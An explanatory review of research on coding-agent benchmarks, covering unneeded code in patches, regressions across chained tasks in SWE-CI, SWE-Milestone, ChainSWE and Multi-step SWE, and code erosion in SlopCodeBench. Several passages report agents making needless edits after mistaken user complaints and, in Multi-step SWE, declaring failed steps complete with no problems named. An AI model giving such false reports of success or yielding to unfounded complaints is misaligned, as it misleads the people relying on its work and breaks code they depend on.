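Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function called `parse_date`, which crashes on an empty string when it should return nothing. A patch like the one in their example might look like this, with plus signs marking the lines that it adds or changes:

```
  parse_date(text):
+     if text is not a string:               # block 1: type check
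+         raise TypeError
      text = strip_spaces(text)
      text = replace(text, "/", "-")
+     if text == "":                         # block 2: the fix
+         return None
      parts = split(text, "-")
      require_length(parts, 3)
+     log("parts:", parts)                   # block 3: debugging message
      year, month, day = to_integers(parts)
      require_range(month, 1, 12)
+     result = make_date(year, month, day)   # block 4: variable renamed from "d"
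+     return result
```

Suppose the tests check an empty string and an ordinary date. Undoing block 2 brings back the crash, so that block is needed. Undoing any other block leaves both tests passing, so the patch's necessity precision is 1/4.

The measure can count useful code as unneeded. If `parse_date` should reject numbers, the type check is useful even though no test covers it. The measure also tests one block at a time, so if two blocks both handled the empty string, undoing either one would change nothing and both would count as unneeded, even though one has to stay. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper limit on the real excess, and use the developers' patches as a baseline.

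### How agents compare with developers

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers when test files are excluded, and 0.86 times as many when only code is counted. With test files included, the ratio is 2.33, close to Luo and colleagues' figure, and the agents seem to over-edit badly. But that ratio counts the agents' tests and leaves out the developers', which SWE-bench stores separately.

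Of the edits that the task tests didn't require, 61 percent changed test files, 13 percent changed documentation, 5 percent changed comments or formatting, and only 21 percent changed code. On DeepSWE, where the tasks mostly involve building features, code made up 58 percent of these edits.

Many reviewers would welcome the extra tests. To check how well these tests catch bugs, Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that the agents had changed. The agents' tests caught 68 percent of them, compared with 46 percent for the existing tests in the same files and 77 percent for the benchmark's scoring tests. About 5 percent of the planted bugs were missed by the scoring tests but caught by the agents' new or strengthened tests.

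For code alone, agents averaged a necessity precision of 0.887 on SWE-bench Verified, and developers averaged 0.864. On average, 11 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. Eleven of the 18 models scored significantly better than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three, all Google Gemini Flash models, did worse. On DeepSWE, agents averaged 0.797 and developers 0.785.

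The 11 percent figure understates how common unneeded code is. Many successful patches have only one code block, and these score a perfect 1 because undoing that block brings back the bug. Across all the agents' patches, 26 percent of code blocks (3,987 of about 15,200) were unneeded by this test, compared with 33 percent for developers.

### Why a stricter check reverses the comparison

Since the task tests miss some useful behaviour, Goel and colleagues examined the unneeded blocks more closely. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short programs, called probes, that used the changed code and printed the results. The researchers ran each probe on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developers' patch. Under this stricter check, a block also counts as needed if it makes the code behave as it does in the developers' patch. The type check in `parse_date` would count as needed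 if the developers' version rejected numbers too.

| A code block counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| makes a task test fail, or loses behaviour found in the developers' patch | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| makes a task test fail, or changes behaviour in any way the probes detect | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

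The developers overtake the agents in the second row because the developers' patch is also the standard. Any block in that patch that affects what a probe prints therefore counts as needed, which reclassified 84 percent of the developers' unneeded blocks that the researchers probed. An agent's block is reclassified only if the agent happened to make the same choice as the developers, and 35 percent were.

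The third row treats agents and developers alike, and the agents again do slightly better. But it is very lenient, because it counts any detectable change as needed, including behaviour that nobody asked for. The fairest conclusion is that agents and developers write similar amounts of unneeded code. The second row still shows that agents add behaviour that the developers chose not to add.

### What the unneeded code does and where it comes from

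Most of the agents' unneeded code changes the program's behaviour. The probes detected a change from 89 percent of the blocks they tested. For example, a block might raise or hide an error on inputs close to those in the issue.

| Effect of the agents' unneeded code blocks | Share |
|---|---|
| Changes behaviour in a way that the developers' patch does not | 44.6% |
| Gives the same behaviour as the developers' patch | 35.5% |
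| Has no effect that the probes detect | 11.5% |
| Changes behaviour, but doesn't fit either group clearly | 8.4% |

Reviewers can't skip this code as clutter, because nearly half of it changes the program's behavior in ways the developers' solution didn't, and the tests won't fail if a change is bad.

Goel and colleagues traced 83 percent of the unneeded code blocks to steps in which the agent was writing its fix, 11 percent to steps in which it was revising the fix, and only 4 percent to steps in which it was exploring or debugging. `parse_date` is unusual because debugging messages almost never remain in a successful patch.

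Resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified are almost no guide to how much unneeded code a model leaves. Claude Sonnet 5 resolved 80.6 percent of tasks and left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved 81.4 percent and left 1.23. On DeepSWE, models that resolved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, even after adjustment for which tasks each model had solved. This partly supports the worry that test scores favour visible output, but it doesn't show that aiming for higher scores caused the extra code.

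### Removing unneeded code automatically

The benchmark's scoring tests don't exist in ordinary work, so an automatic clean-up has to rely on something else. Goel and colleagues tried having the model justify each part of its patch and drop the parts it couldn't. They also tried removing every code block they could without making the available tests fail. They judged the removals by the stricter check.

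| Method | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks that it removed | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reviews its own patch | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests and the project's existing tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning finds about twice as much unneeded code as self-review, but more than half of what it removes is needed, and it breaks at least one patch in ten. Most of its mistakes involve behaviour that neither set of tests covers. Pruning could be run on only 2,495 of the patches, because the others had no suitable test command or failed a preliminary check. Removing only the blocks that both methods selected kept 98.3 percent of patches working, but removed only 27 percent of the unneeded blocks.

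Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed made little difference, because it had already written most of the unneeded code by then. For now, self-review is safer to run automatically, and pruning is better for suggesting removals that a person then checks.

Rewriting the whole patch may work better than deleting blocks. Luo and colleagues trained a small model to turn finished patches into more concise ones. Across four systems, the patches were on average 242 percent larger than the developers' before rewriting and 4 percent larger after. In almost every setting, the rewritten patches resolved at least as many tasks as the originals. The reduction was measured by size, so the result doesn't show how much of the removed material was unneeded code and how much was useful tests.

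### Restraint when no change is needed

Goel and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that a large patch is bloated. The results don't contradict FixedBench, because every run in the study began with code that needed changing and ended with a successful patch. FixedBench tasks need no edits, so a patch that changes any code would have a necessity precision of 0, and the correct, empty patch would have no score. A model could fix real bugs without unnecessary edits and still change working code whenever it received an out-of-date bug report.

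None of the five models in FixedBench is among the 18 in the Microsoft study, some of which are much newer, so we can't tell from these results whether the same models would do well or poorly on both.

In a newer study, *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested Google's Gemini models, including 3.8 Flash and 4.0 Argon, in coding sessions with a simulated user. The user sometimes complained about code that worked, without giving an example of a failure. Depending on the model, agents edited the code after 56 to 80 percent of these mistaken complaints. Most of the edits did no detectable damage, but for the two models named here, working features broke in 5.0 and 7.9 percent of cases. These figures aren't directly comparable to FixedBench, because a complaint puts more pressure on an agent than an old bug report does, but models newer than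 those of early 2026 clearly still make needless edits.

Bui also found the same trade-off as in the tests on partly fixed code. Under rules that told it to stand firm, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the code unchanged after 54 to 70 percent of valid bug reports. A more promising approach was to have the agent record what it had checked, and how confident it was, before it read the complaint. This reduced needless edits to between 23 and 50 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash still tried to fix the problem after all 11 valid reports. The timing seems to matter, since writing the same record after reading the complaint gave less than a quarter of the benefit in a separate test on reports and calculations.

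LogicStar, a company that helped create FixedBench, has tried separating the decision to act from the coding. An agent first investigates a request without being able to edit anything. In a trial on 19 new requests, this step let through 9 of the 10 changes that the project wanted and blocked 7 of the 9 that someone had already declined. The trial is tiny and the company sells coding agents, but the trial tests both for letting through unwanted changes and for blocking wanted ones.

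## Following a codebase through months of real changes

The studies covered so far judge one patch at a time. In a sequential benchmark, a careless edit in an early task can cause problems in a later one. Researchers have built several of these benchmarks from the histories of real projects. Agents do much worse on them than on isolated tasks, but working out how much of the drop comes from their own earlier edits takes care.

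### How SWE-CI works

The April 2026 version of SWE-CI, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task pairs two commits (saved versions of the code) from a project's history, made on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Larger sets also exist, including a release of 226 tasks that *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses.

The agents start from the earlier version and try to make it pass the later version's tests. An "architect" agent and a "programmer" agent share the work:

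1. The harness runs the later version's tests on the current code and collects the failures.
2. The architect reads the failures, the tests and the code, and writes between one and five requirements. Its instructions favour changes with the greatest benefit, then fixes to shared, low-level code.
3. The programmer implements the requirements. It may read the tests but not edit them, and neither agent may run any.
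4. The harness runs the tests again, and the loop continues until they all pass or the agents have had 20 rounds.

The agents aim for the final version from the start and decide for themselves how to reach it, rather than working through the 71 commits one by one.

### How EvoScore rewards later progress

Write *n(c)* for the number of tests that a codebase *c* passes. The starting code is *c₀*, the developers' later version is *c\**, and the agents' code after round *i* is *cᵢ*. The normalised change measures how far a codebase has moved from the starting code:

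> a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) ÷ (n(c\*) − n(c₀)) if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)
>
> a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) ÷ n(c₀) otherwise

A value of 1 means that the code passes as many tests as the developers' version, 0 means no net progress, and −1 means that nothing passes any more. EvoScore is a weighted average over the *N* rounds:

> EvoScore = (γ¹a(c₁) + γ²a(c₂) + ... + γᴺa(c_N)) ÷ (γ¹ + γ² + ... + γᴺ)

Every round counts equally when γ = 1, and later rounds count more when γ is higher. Suppose the starting code passes 40 of 100 tests, the developers' version passes all 100, and two agents each work for three rounds.

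| | Tests passed after each round | Normalised change | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80, 70, 60 | 0.67, 0.50, 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Agent B | 60, 70, 80 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

At γ = 1.5 the three rounds have weights of 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375, which add up to 7.125. Agent B's score is therefore (1.5 × 0.33 + 2.25 × 0.50 + 3.375 × 0.67) ÷ 7.125, or 0.54.

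The idea is that agents writing well-designed code should do better in the later rounds. As γ grows, the weight shifts to the last round, and EvoScore approaches a measure of the final result alone. Models rank in much the same order by EvoScore as by the share of tasks they completely solve. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that EvoScore works, but it also means that a model's results in earlier rounds added little to what the final test results showed.

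### What 20 models did on SWE-CI

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight providers. Newer models generally did better than older ones, but most models solved fewer than half of the tasks. Progress was fastest in the first four rounds. Weaker models tended to use up their rounds without finishing, so extra attempts didn't make up for lower ability.

The most quoted result is the zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which a model never broke a previously passing test. Most models scored below 25 percent, and only two, both Claude Opus models, scored above 50 percent.

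This is a strict measure. A model with a 7 percent chance of breaking something in each round would complete 20 rounds without a regression only 23 percent of the time, and slower models go through more rounds, so they have more chances to break something. A regression also counts even if the agents repair it in the next round, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating regressions as lasting damage. Most importantly, neither agent could run the tests, so the programmer could not see that it had broken one before the round ended. The rates are useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but they probably overstate how often an agent that could run the tests would leave something broken.

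Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' finished code with the developers' version on two static metrics, which are computed from the code without running it. The Maintainability Index falls as code gets longer, uses more operators and operands, or has more independent paths through it (its cyclomatic complexity). Pylint checks Python code for style problems and likely errors. On tasks that the models solved, all 20 models scored below the human code on the Maintainability Index, but 15 scored above it on Pylint.

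The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers did. The SWE-CI paper concludes that the developers used their extra lines to improve the code's structure, while the models did the minimum needed for the immediate requirements. But the programmer agent had instructions to make only necessary changes and not expand the scope. The developers had no such instructions, and their version includes months of work that no test checks, possibly including refactoring. The comparison is decent evidence that the agents' code had a worse structure, but not that they would have neglected structure if asked to maintain it.

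### Whether a falling score means poor code

SWE-CI's central inference is that an agent whose scores fall or stop rising wrote code that was hard to build on, but the later requirements may simply be harder. The architect picks the most rewarding changes first, so the easy gains come early and even an agent that wrote flawless code would slow down. The SWE-CI paper explains the slowdown after the first few rounds this way.

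Harder requirements explain a flat score better than a falling one. Agent A in the example passed 20 fewer tests in the third round than in the first, so it must have broken things that worked. That doesn't show that its code was hard to maintain, because a careless agent can break well-structured code, especially if it can't run the tests.

A bigger problem is that the architect in SWE-CI can see the target tests. Before writing any code, the agents can read tests for everything the software will need over months of development, and can plan for changes that a real maintainer could only guess at. This should make the tasks easier, so the low scores still suggest limited ability, but they are weaker evidence of whether the agents' designs leave room for change.

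Evaluators could address the difficulty problem by giving the same agent the same later task on the developers' code. SWE-Milestone includes this comparison, but SWE-CI does not.

### How SWE-Milestone rebuilds a project's history

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reveals requirements gradually. The benchmark appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under its original name, *EvoClaw*.

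Its tasks are milestones, groups of commits that together deliver one piece of functionality. Deng and colleagues chose this size because single commits range from typo fixes to major features, while a whole release combines hundreds of interdependent changes. SWE-EVO (Thai and colleagues, 2025) uses whole releases. Each task covers all the changes between two consecutive versions, about 611 lines on average. This tests a large, realistic amount of work, but SWE-EVO resets the code after every task, as SWE-bench does.

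Language-model agents, with some human guidance, sort each project's commits into milestones and build a graph of which milestones depend on which. In an online shop, for example, shared wish lists might depend on wish lists, which depend on customer accounts, while a currency converter depends on none of them. The pipeline then rebuilds the code at each milestone and checks that it compiles and that its tests run.

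The finished benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages, and 109 dependencies between the milestones. Some histories cover as much as 750 days, according to *EvoClaw*, a post by OpenHands, which makes one of the harnesses in the study. For each milestone, a language model wrote a specification from the developers' patch, and human experts checked it. The specifications average 1,348 words.

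In the continuous runs, the agent receives a milestone once it has finished that milestone's prerequisites. Everything it writes stays in the codebase. After each milestone, the evaluators test a copy of the code, and the agent carries on. In the isolated runs, the agent gets the same milestones one at a time, each starting from the developers' code.

Deng and colleagues score new work and preservation separately, then combine them:

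> recall = required tests fixed ÷ all required tests
>
> precision = (tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)
>
> score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The required tests are the fail-to-pass tests, and the broken ones are pass-to-pass tests that now fail. If a milestone has 20 required tests and the agent fixes 16 without breaking anything, its recall is 0.80, its precision is 1 and its score is 0.89. If it also breaks 48 older tests, its precision drops to 0.26 and its score to 0.39.

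The average milestone has 6,218 pass-to-pass tests and only 17 fail-to-pass tests, so 48 broken tests are a small share of the total. One mistake in a widely used function could easily break that many. A score of 39 percent therefore doesn't mean that most of the software has stopped working.

### The gap between isolated and continuous runs

On isolated milestones, the leading models scored over 80 percent. In the continuous runs, the best score was 38 percent. These are some of the 15 combinations of model and harness:

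| Model and harness | Score | Precision | Recall | Milestones fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 38.0% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 29.6% | 29.6% | 47.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 28.9% | 27.8% | 49.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

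Gemini 3 Pro had the highest resolve rate, at 13.4 percent. This rate is a share of milestones, but the plain-language summary on the conference's *EvoClaw* page incorrectly gives a similar figure as the share of projects that agents completed.

The largest gap was on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2 percent on isolated milestones and 21.1 percent in the continuous run. The milestones were the same in both settings, so harder requirements can't explain the gap. A high score requires both good precision and good recall, so the isolated scores also show that agents can add features without breaking much when they start from sound code.

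Recall was higher than precision in all 15 combinations. That seems to support the worry that agents favour new output over preserving existing behaviour, but the two figures aren't on the same scale because there are many more old tests to break. The trend over time is better evidence. Deng and colleagues found that, for every model, cumulative recall kept rising almost in a straight line as the runs went on, while cumulative precision levelled off. The agents could still build what the next specification required, but they didn't stop regressions from accumulating.

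To find out how, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and followed each test it broke through the rest of the run. Failures inherited from earlier milestones and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the total. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged how each chain of failures had begun. It attributed about 57 percent of the recorded failures to faulty logic, meaning the agent had changed the right thing but done so incorrectly. It attributed the rest to missing pieces or to unnecessary changes that broke working code.

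An unrepaired regression can also stop later milestones from counting as resolved, however well the agent does the new work. This helps explain why the agents mostly resolved early milestones. Scoring this way is fair for a codebase that people have to use, but it makes the resolve rate a poor measure of how hard the later work was.

One advantage of continuous work was that agents already knew the codebase, so through much of the first half of a run they typically needed fewer steps than on the same milestones in isolation, at one point about 17 percent fewer. Later they needed more because they spent time debugging. Within each harness, models that read and searched the code more tended to score higher. The worst results came from runs where agents kept re-editing the same files and rarely ran tests. These are only correlations among a few models, so they don't show that more reading or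 testing would have raised the weaker models' scores.

Deng and colleagues excluded commits from the benchmark if they touched only documentation or had no clear ties to other commits. They acknowledge that this may underrepresent independent maintenance work. Early mistakes would probably spread less in a project where most repairs are largely unrelated.

### Separating the agent's code from its memory

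The continuous agents in SWE-Milestone started from different code than the isolated ones, and they also worked in long sessions in which the harness had to summarise or discard old material. Confusion from those sessions could have caused some of the drop.

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, tested the two separately. They linked 304 bug fixes from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long, in which the fixes overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. Seven models attempted each chain under three conditions:

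- from the developers' code, with correct fixes for all the earlier bugs;
- from the agent's own code, with a new conversation for each bug;
- from the agent's own code, with the conversation carried over.

Averaged over all models and settings, agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when they started from the developers' code. When they started from their own code, they fixed 36.5 percent in a new conversation and 36.9 percent when they continued the old one. Continuing the conversation made almost no difference on average, although it helped GPT-5.5. The drop therefore came mainly from the state of the code.

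The results by position in the chain also deal with the objection that later tasks may be harder:

| Model and starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, developers' code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5, its own code | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, developers' code | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, its own code | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

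When agents started from the developers' code, the later bugs were, if anything, easier. When they built on their own code, their success rate fell by more than half by the third bug. Part of the gap may come from the tests for the earlier bugs, which the developers' code included along with the fixes. Comparing the two starting points still does much to separate the effect of inherited code from that of task difficulty, although Pan and colleagues, whose paired design separates the two, write that ChainSWE can't.

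Yet the share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug fell only from 20.0 to 17.0 percent. Jin and colleagues give this figure less weight because one missed bug fails the whole chain. Still, it suggests that when the agents' early fixes were right, their code was nearly as good a base for the next fix as the developers' code. Most of the harm to later fixes seems to come from earlier fixes that failed, rather than from working code that was hard to extend.

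The researchers also checked whether the agents had changed too much or too little in earlier fixes. In one chain, an agent rewrote three unrelated files, and all eight tests for a later bug failed. In another, the developers had changed five files, but the agent edited only the two that the issue named, and a later fix failed because the supporting changes were missing. Where the researchers could trace a failure to a single shared file, changing too little was the cause about nine times as often as changing too much.

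This suggests that incomplete fixes do more harm to later work than needless edits do. But the researchers define "too little" relative to the reference patch, and they admit that some later tests depend on details missing from the earlier issues. No agent could have known to make those changes, so the nine-to-one ratio probably overstates how careless the agents were.

### Results for models from late 2026

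The newest models in the SWE-Milestone paper date from early 2026. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reported results in November for nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests on one codebase, and the agent has two to four hours for each request. About half the tasks start from existing open-source code, and in the rest the agent builds the software from scratch. A task counts as solved only if the agent passes every step.

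| Model | Whole tasks solved | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 36.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 13.9% |

The gap between the two columns would appear even if earlier steps had no effect on later ones, so it doesn't by itself show that agents perform worse as a task goes on. If Opus 5.5 had a 56.8 percent chance of passing each step independently, it would complete an eight-step task, the median length, about 1 percent of the time. It actually solved 18.5 percent of tasks, because the steps it passed were concentrated in certain tasks.

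Across all nine models, the pass rate fell from 40.7 percent in the first fifth of a task to 27.8 percent in the last fifth. Agents passed 70.2 percent of steps that followed a success, but 14.1 percent of those that followed a failure. Both patterns could arise because early mistakes spoil later work, or simply because some tasks are hard throughout and later steps are harder than early ones. Running each step on its own, starting from correct code, would help tell these explanations apart, but Zeng and colleagues leave that to future work.

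The scores also can't be compared with those from SWE-Milestone to see whether models have improved. In 18 of the tasks, for example, the agent has to make a library faster, and it passes a step only if its speed-up is greater than the reference solution's. The results do show that the best models of late 2026 still fail many steps in long projects, even when they have hours for each step.

Agents rarely failed for lack of time. Only 12 percent of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no problems. The reliability of these reports varied by model. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported a step as complete and named no problems, the step failed 26 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for Grok 4.7.

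A false report of success matters more in a sequence of tasks than in a single one, because the next request builds on the faulty code. In one task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. The code inherited from the previous release did the same, so the agent accepted the result and stopped with more than three hours left.

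## Agents extending their own programs

Most of the sequential benchmarks described so far start from code that people designed, so the agent inherits a structure it can follow. In SlopCodeBench, the agent starts with an empty folder, writes a program and keeps extending it as the specification grows, so any weakness in the design is the agent's own. Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison leads the project.

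### How SlopCodeBench works

The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight steps each, for a total of 196 steps. The programs include a backup scheduler, a password manager and a tool that answers database queries from ordinary files.

At each step of SlopCodeBench, the agent receives an extended specification and the code it wrote earlier, but none of its earlier conversation. The specification fixes the program's inputs and outputs, and the agent chooses the files, functions and data structures. The agent never sees the tests and doesn't know what later steps will require. That makes SlopCodeBench a better test than SWE-CI of whether a design can accommodate later changes, because agents in SWE-CI can read the final tests from the start.

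The benchmark reports three pass rates:

- core, the share of steps where the code passes the tests of the main behaviour;
- isolated, the share where it passes all the tests written for that step;
- strict, the share where it does so and the agent also solved every earlier step.

The strict rate is harsh because a few failed tests at the first step can rule out credit for every step of a problem. Orlanski reports that, on a problem asking for a server that runs commands, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each passed 43 of the 45 tests at the first step. Those failures kept both models from earning strict credit for any of the six steps, although GPT-5.3 Codex passed 184 of 187 tests at step 5.

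### A code-search tool in five steps

One of the problems is a tool that searches source code according to a list of rules.

1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or for a regular expression, which is a formula describing a pattern of characters.
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files, and each rule can name the languages it applies to.
3. It matches the structure of code. A pattern such as `print($X)` has to find every call to `print`, whatever is inside the brackets, and report what `$X` stood for.
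4. The last two steps add rules that match a kind of code, such as any literal value, along with automatic replacement of the matched code and more languages.

Here are two ways to write the first step:

```
# Shortcut: each kind of rule builds its own results
find_matches(text, rules):
    for rule in rules:
        if rule.kind == "exact":
            for place in find_text(text, rule):
                add {rule.id, place.start, place.end}
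        if rule.kind == "regex":
            for place in find_regex(text, rule):
                add {rule.id, place.start, place.end}

# Shared design: each rule finds its own matches
find_matches(text, rules):
    for rule in rules:
        for place in rule.match(text):
            add {rule.id, place.start, place.end}
```

Both versions pass the tests for the first two steps. At step 3, an agent with the shared design only has to write a new kind of rule, while an agent that took the shortcut has to rewrite the function or add another copy of the code that builds the results.

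Agents tended to duplicate code when extending their own programs. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski traces what several of them did at step 3. GPT-5.2-Codex pasted the result-building code twice more into the same function, which grew to over 140 lines. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max handled the new rules in a separate code path, so changing the output format would require edits in four places. Claude Opus 4.5 did better, adding one branch to the existing function and putting the new logic in its own class. GPT-5.3 Codex had something close to a shared design at step 1, but Orlanski found that it bypassed this design at step 3 and wrote a second path.

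In early trials on this problem, Orlanski found that almost every run passed the first two steps, but none passed step 3, which required the agent to parse code, or any later step. The shortcut may not have caused this, because parsing code is harder than searching text. Orlanski later compared two newer models at step 3. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40 of 44 tests by matching segments of text, while GPT-5.3 Codex used a proper syntax parser and passed 36. The parser was too strict and rejected valid patterns. A tidier `find_matches` would not have prevented this, because the mistake was about what the program should accept.

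### Structural erosion and verbosity

SlopCodeBench has two static metrics for code quality. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complex functions. Each function has a mass, which depends on its cyclomatic complexity and its length:

> mass = complexity × √(lines of code)
>
> erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160. The small ones have a mass of 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 80 together. Erosion is 160 ÷ 240, or 0.67.

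The erosion score depends heavily on the cut-off at 10. A complexity of 16 means 15 branches. If the agent split the large function into two, with 8 branches in one and 7 in the other, their complexities would be 9 and 8, and erosion would drop from 0.67 to 0, although the program would still contain every branch. Shorter functions are often easier to test, so the split could be a real improvement, but this is a big change in the score for a modest edit.

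Verbosity covers waste and repetition:

> verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other lines ÷ all lines of code

A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. There are 205 rules for wasteful patterns, such as nested conditions that could be combined into one. Orlanski illustrates duplication with a circuit simulator, for which Claude Opus 4.5 had written a 65-line function to read numbers. When the next step required numbers with unknown digits, the model copied the function into a new 75-line version, and it didn't merge the two in any of the remaining steps.

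### Results for 15 models

Orlanski's team tested 15 models, and none solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 had the best strict rate, 14.8 percent, or 29 of the 196 steps. Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The cost per step grew 2.2 times. Some increase is unavoidable because a larger program takes longer to read, even when it is well organised.

Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from copying. Duplication rose by 96 percent over the course of a problem, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3 percent. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

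Some of this growth was in functions that agents kept adding to because it was convenient. In a tool for managing computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7's `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth step, the agent had replaced the library with a hand-written loop containing two near-identical branches for each of seven options.

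The agents had little reason to do otherwise. The standard prompt calls for a program that completely solves the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do." Orlanski chose this wording to avoid steering agents towards a particular approach, but it implies that nothing beyond the specification matters. The results show what agents do by default under that instruction, which is useful because many users ask for little more.

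The benchmark also can't show how many later failures the agents' earlier code caused, because no run starts a later step from a correct reference program. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) includes such runs. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they extended a reference solution than when they built on their own work, which agrees with the results from ChainSWE.

### Newer models

The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page includes models released since then. These are some of its 34 runs, all on the full set of problems:

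| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
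| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 | $2.17 |

GPT-6 Astra set the record strict rate with 32 steps, three more than GPT-5.5. That is surprisingly little progress given how far models have advanced on other coding tasks in the same period. Chained scoring is part of the reason, because an agent that misreads one detail at step 1 fails the whole problem. The core rates are much higher, so the agents usually get the main behaviour right.

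More reasoning produced cleaner code but did not reliably increase the number of steps solved. Raising Claude Opus 5.5 from medium to extra high effort reduced its erosion from 0.70 to 0.50 and quadrupled its cost per step, but the model solved three fewer steps by the strict measure. GPT-6 Astra also wrote cleaner code at the higher setting and solved three more steps.

Some rows on the leaderboard come from runs with special prompts, but the page doesn't mark them. The lowest erosion score, 0.28, comes from a GPT-5.4 run in which the prompt asked for clean code. The column meant to give the share of lines that match a wasteful pattern is also mislabelled or miscalculated, because it is above 0.76 in every run, while verbosity, which includes those lines, never exceeds 0.51. The page gives only averages over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the newest models' code still gets worse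 from step to step.

### The comparison with human repositories

Orlanski's team computed the same metrics for 473 Python repositories, taking up to 30 commits from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
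| Typical rise in verbosity per step or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The agents' code was about twice as eroded as code written by people, and more than twice as verbose. The human-written code usually became more verbose too, but much more slowly.

This compares very different kinds of software. The human repositories are mostly mature projects, some maintained for decades, while the agents' programs are days old at most. The human projects were also not built from the SlopCodeBench specifications, and some kinds of program may need more branching than others. For instance, a program that reads dozens of command-line options will tend to have at least one complicated function.

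The growth rates are even harder to compare. One SlopCodeBench step adds a substantial set of features, whereas a commit may only fix a typo, and the sampled commits can be any distance apart. Both metrics are also shares of the whole program, so a badly written 200-line function can greatly change the score of a 1,000-line program but would barely affect that of a million-line project.

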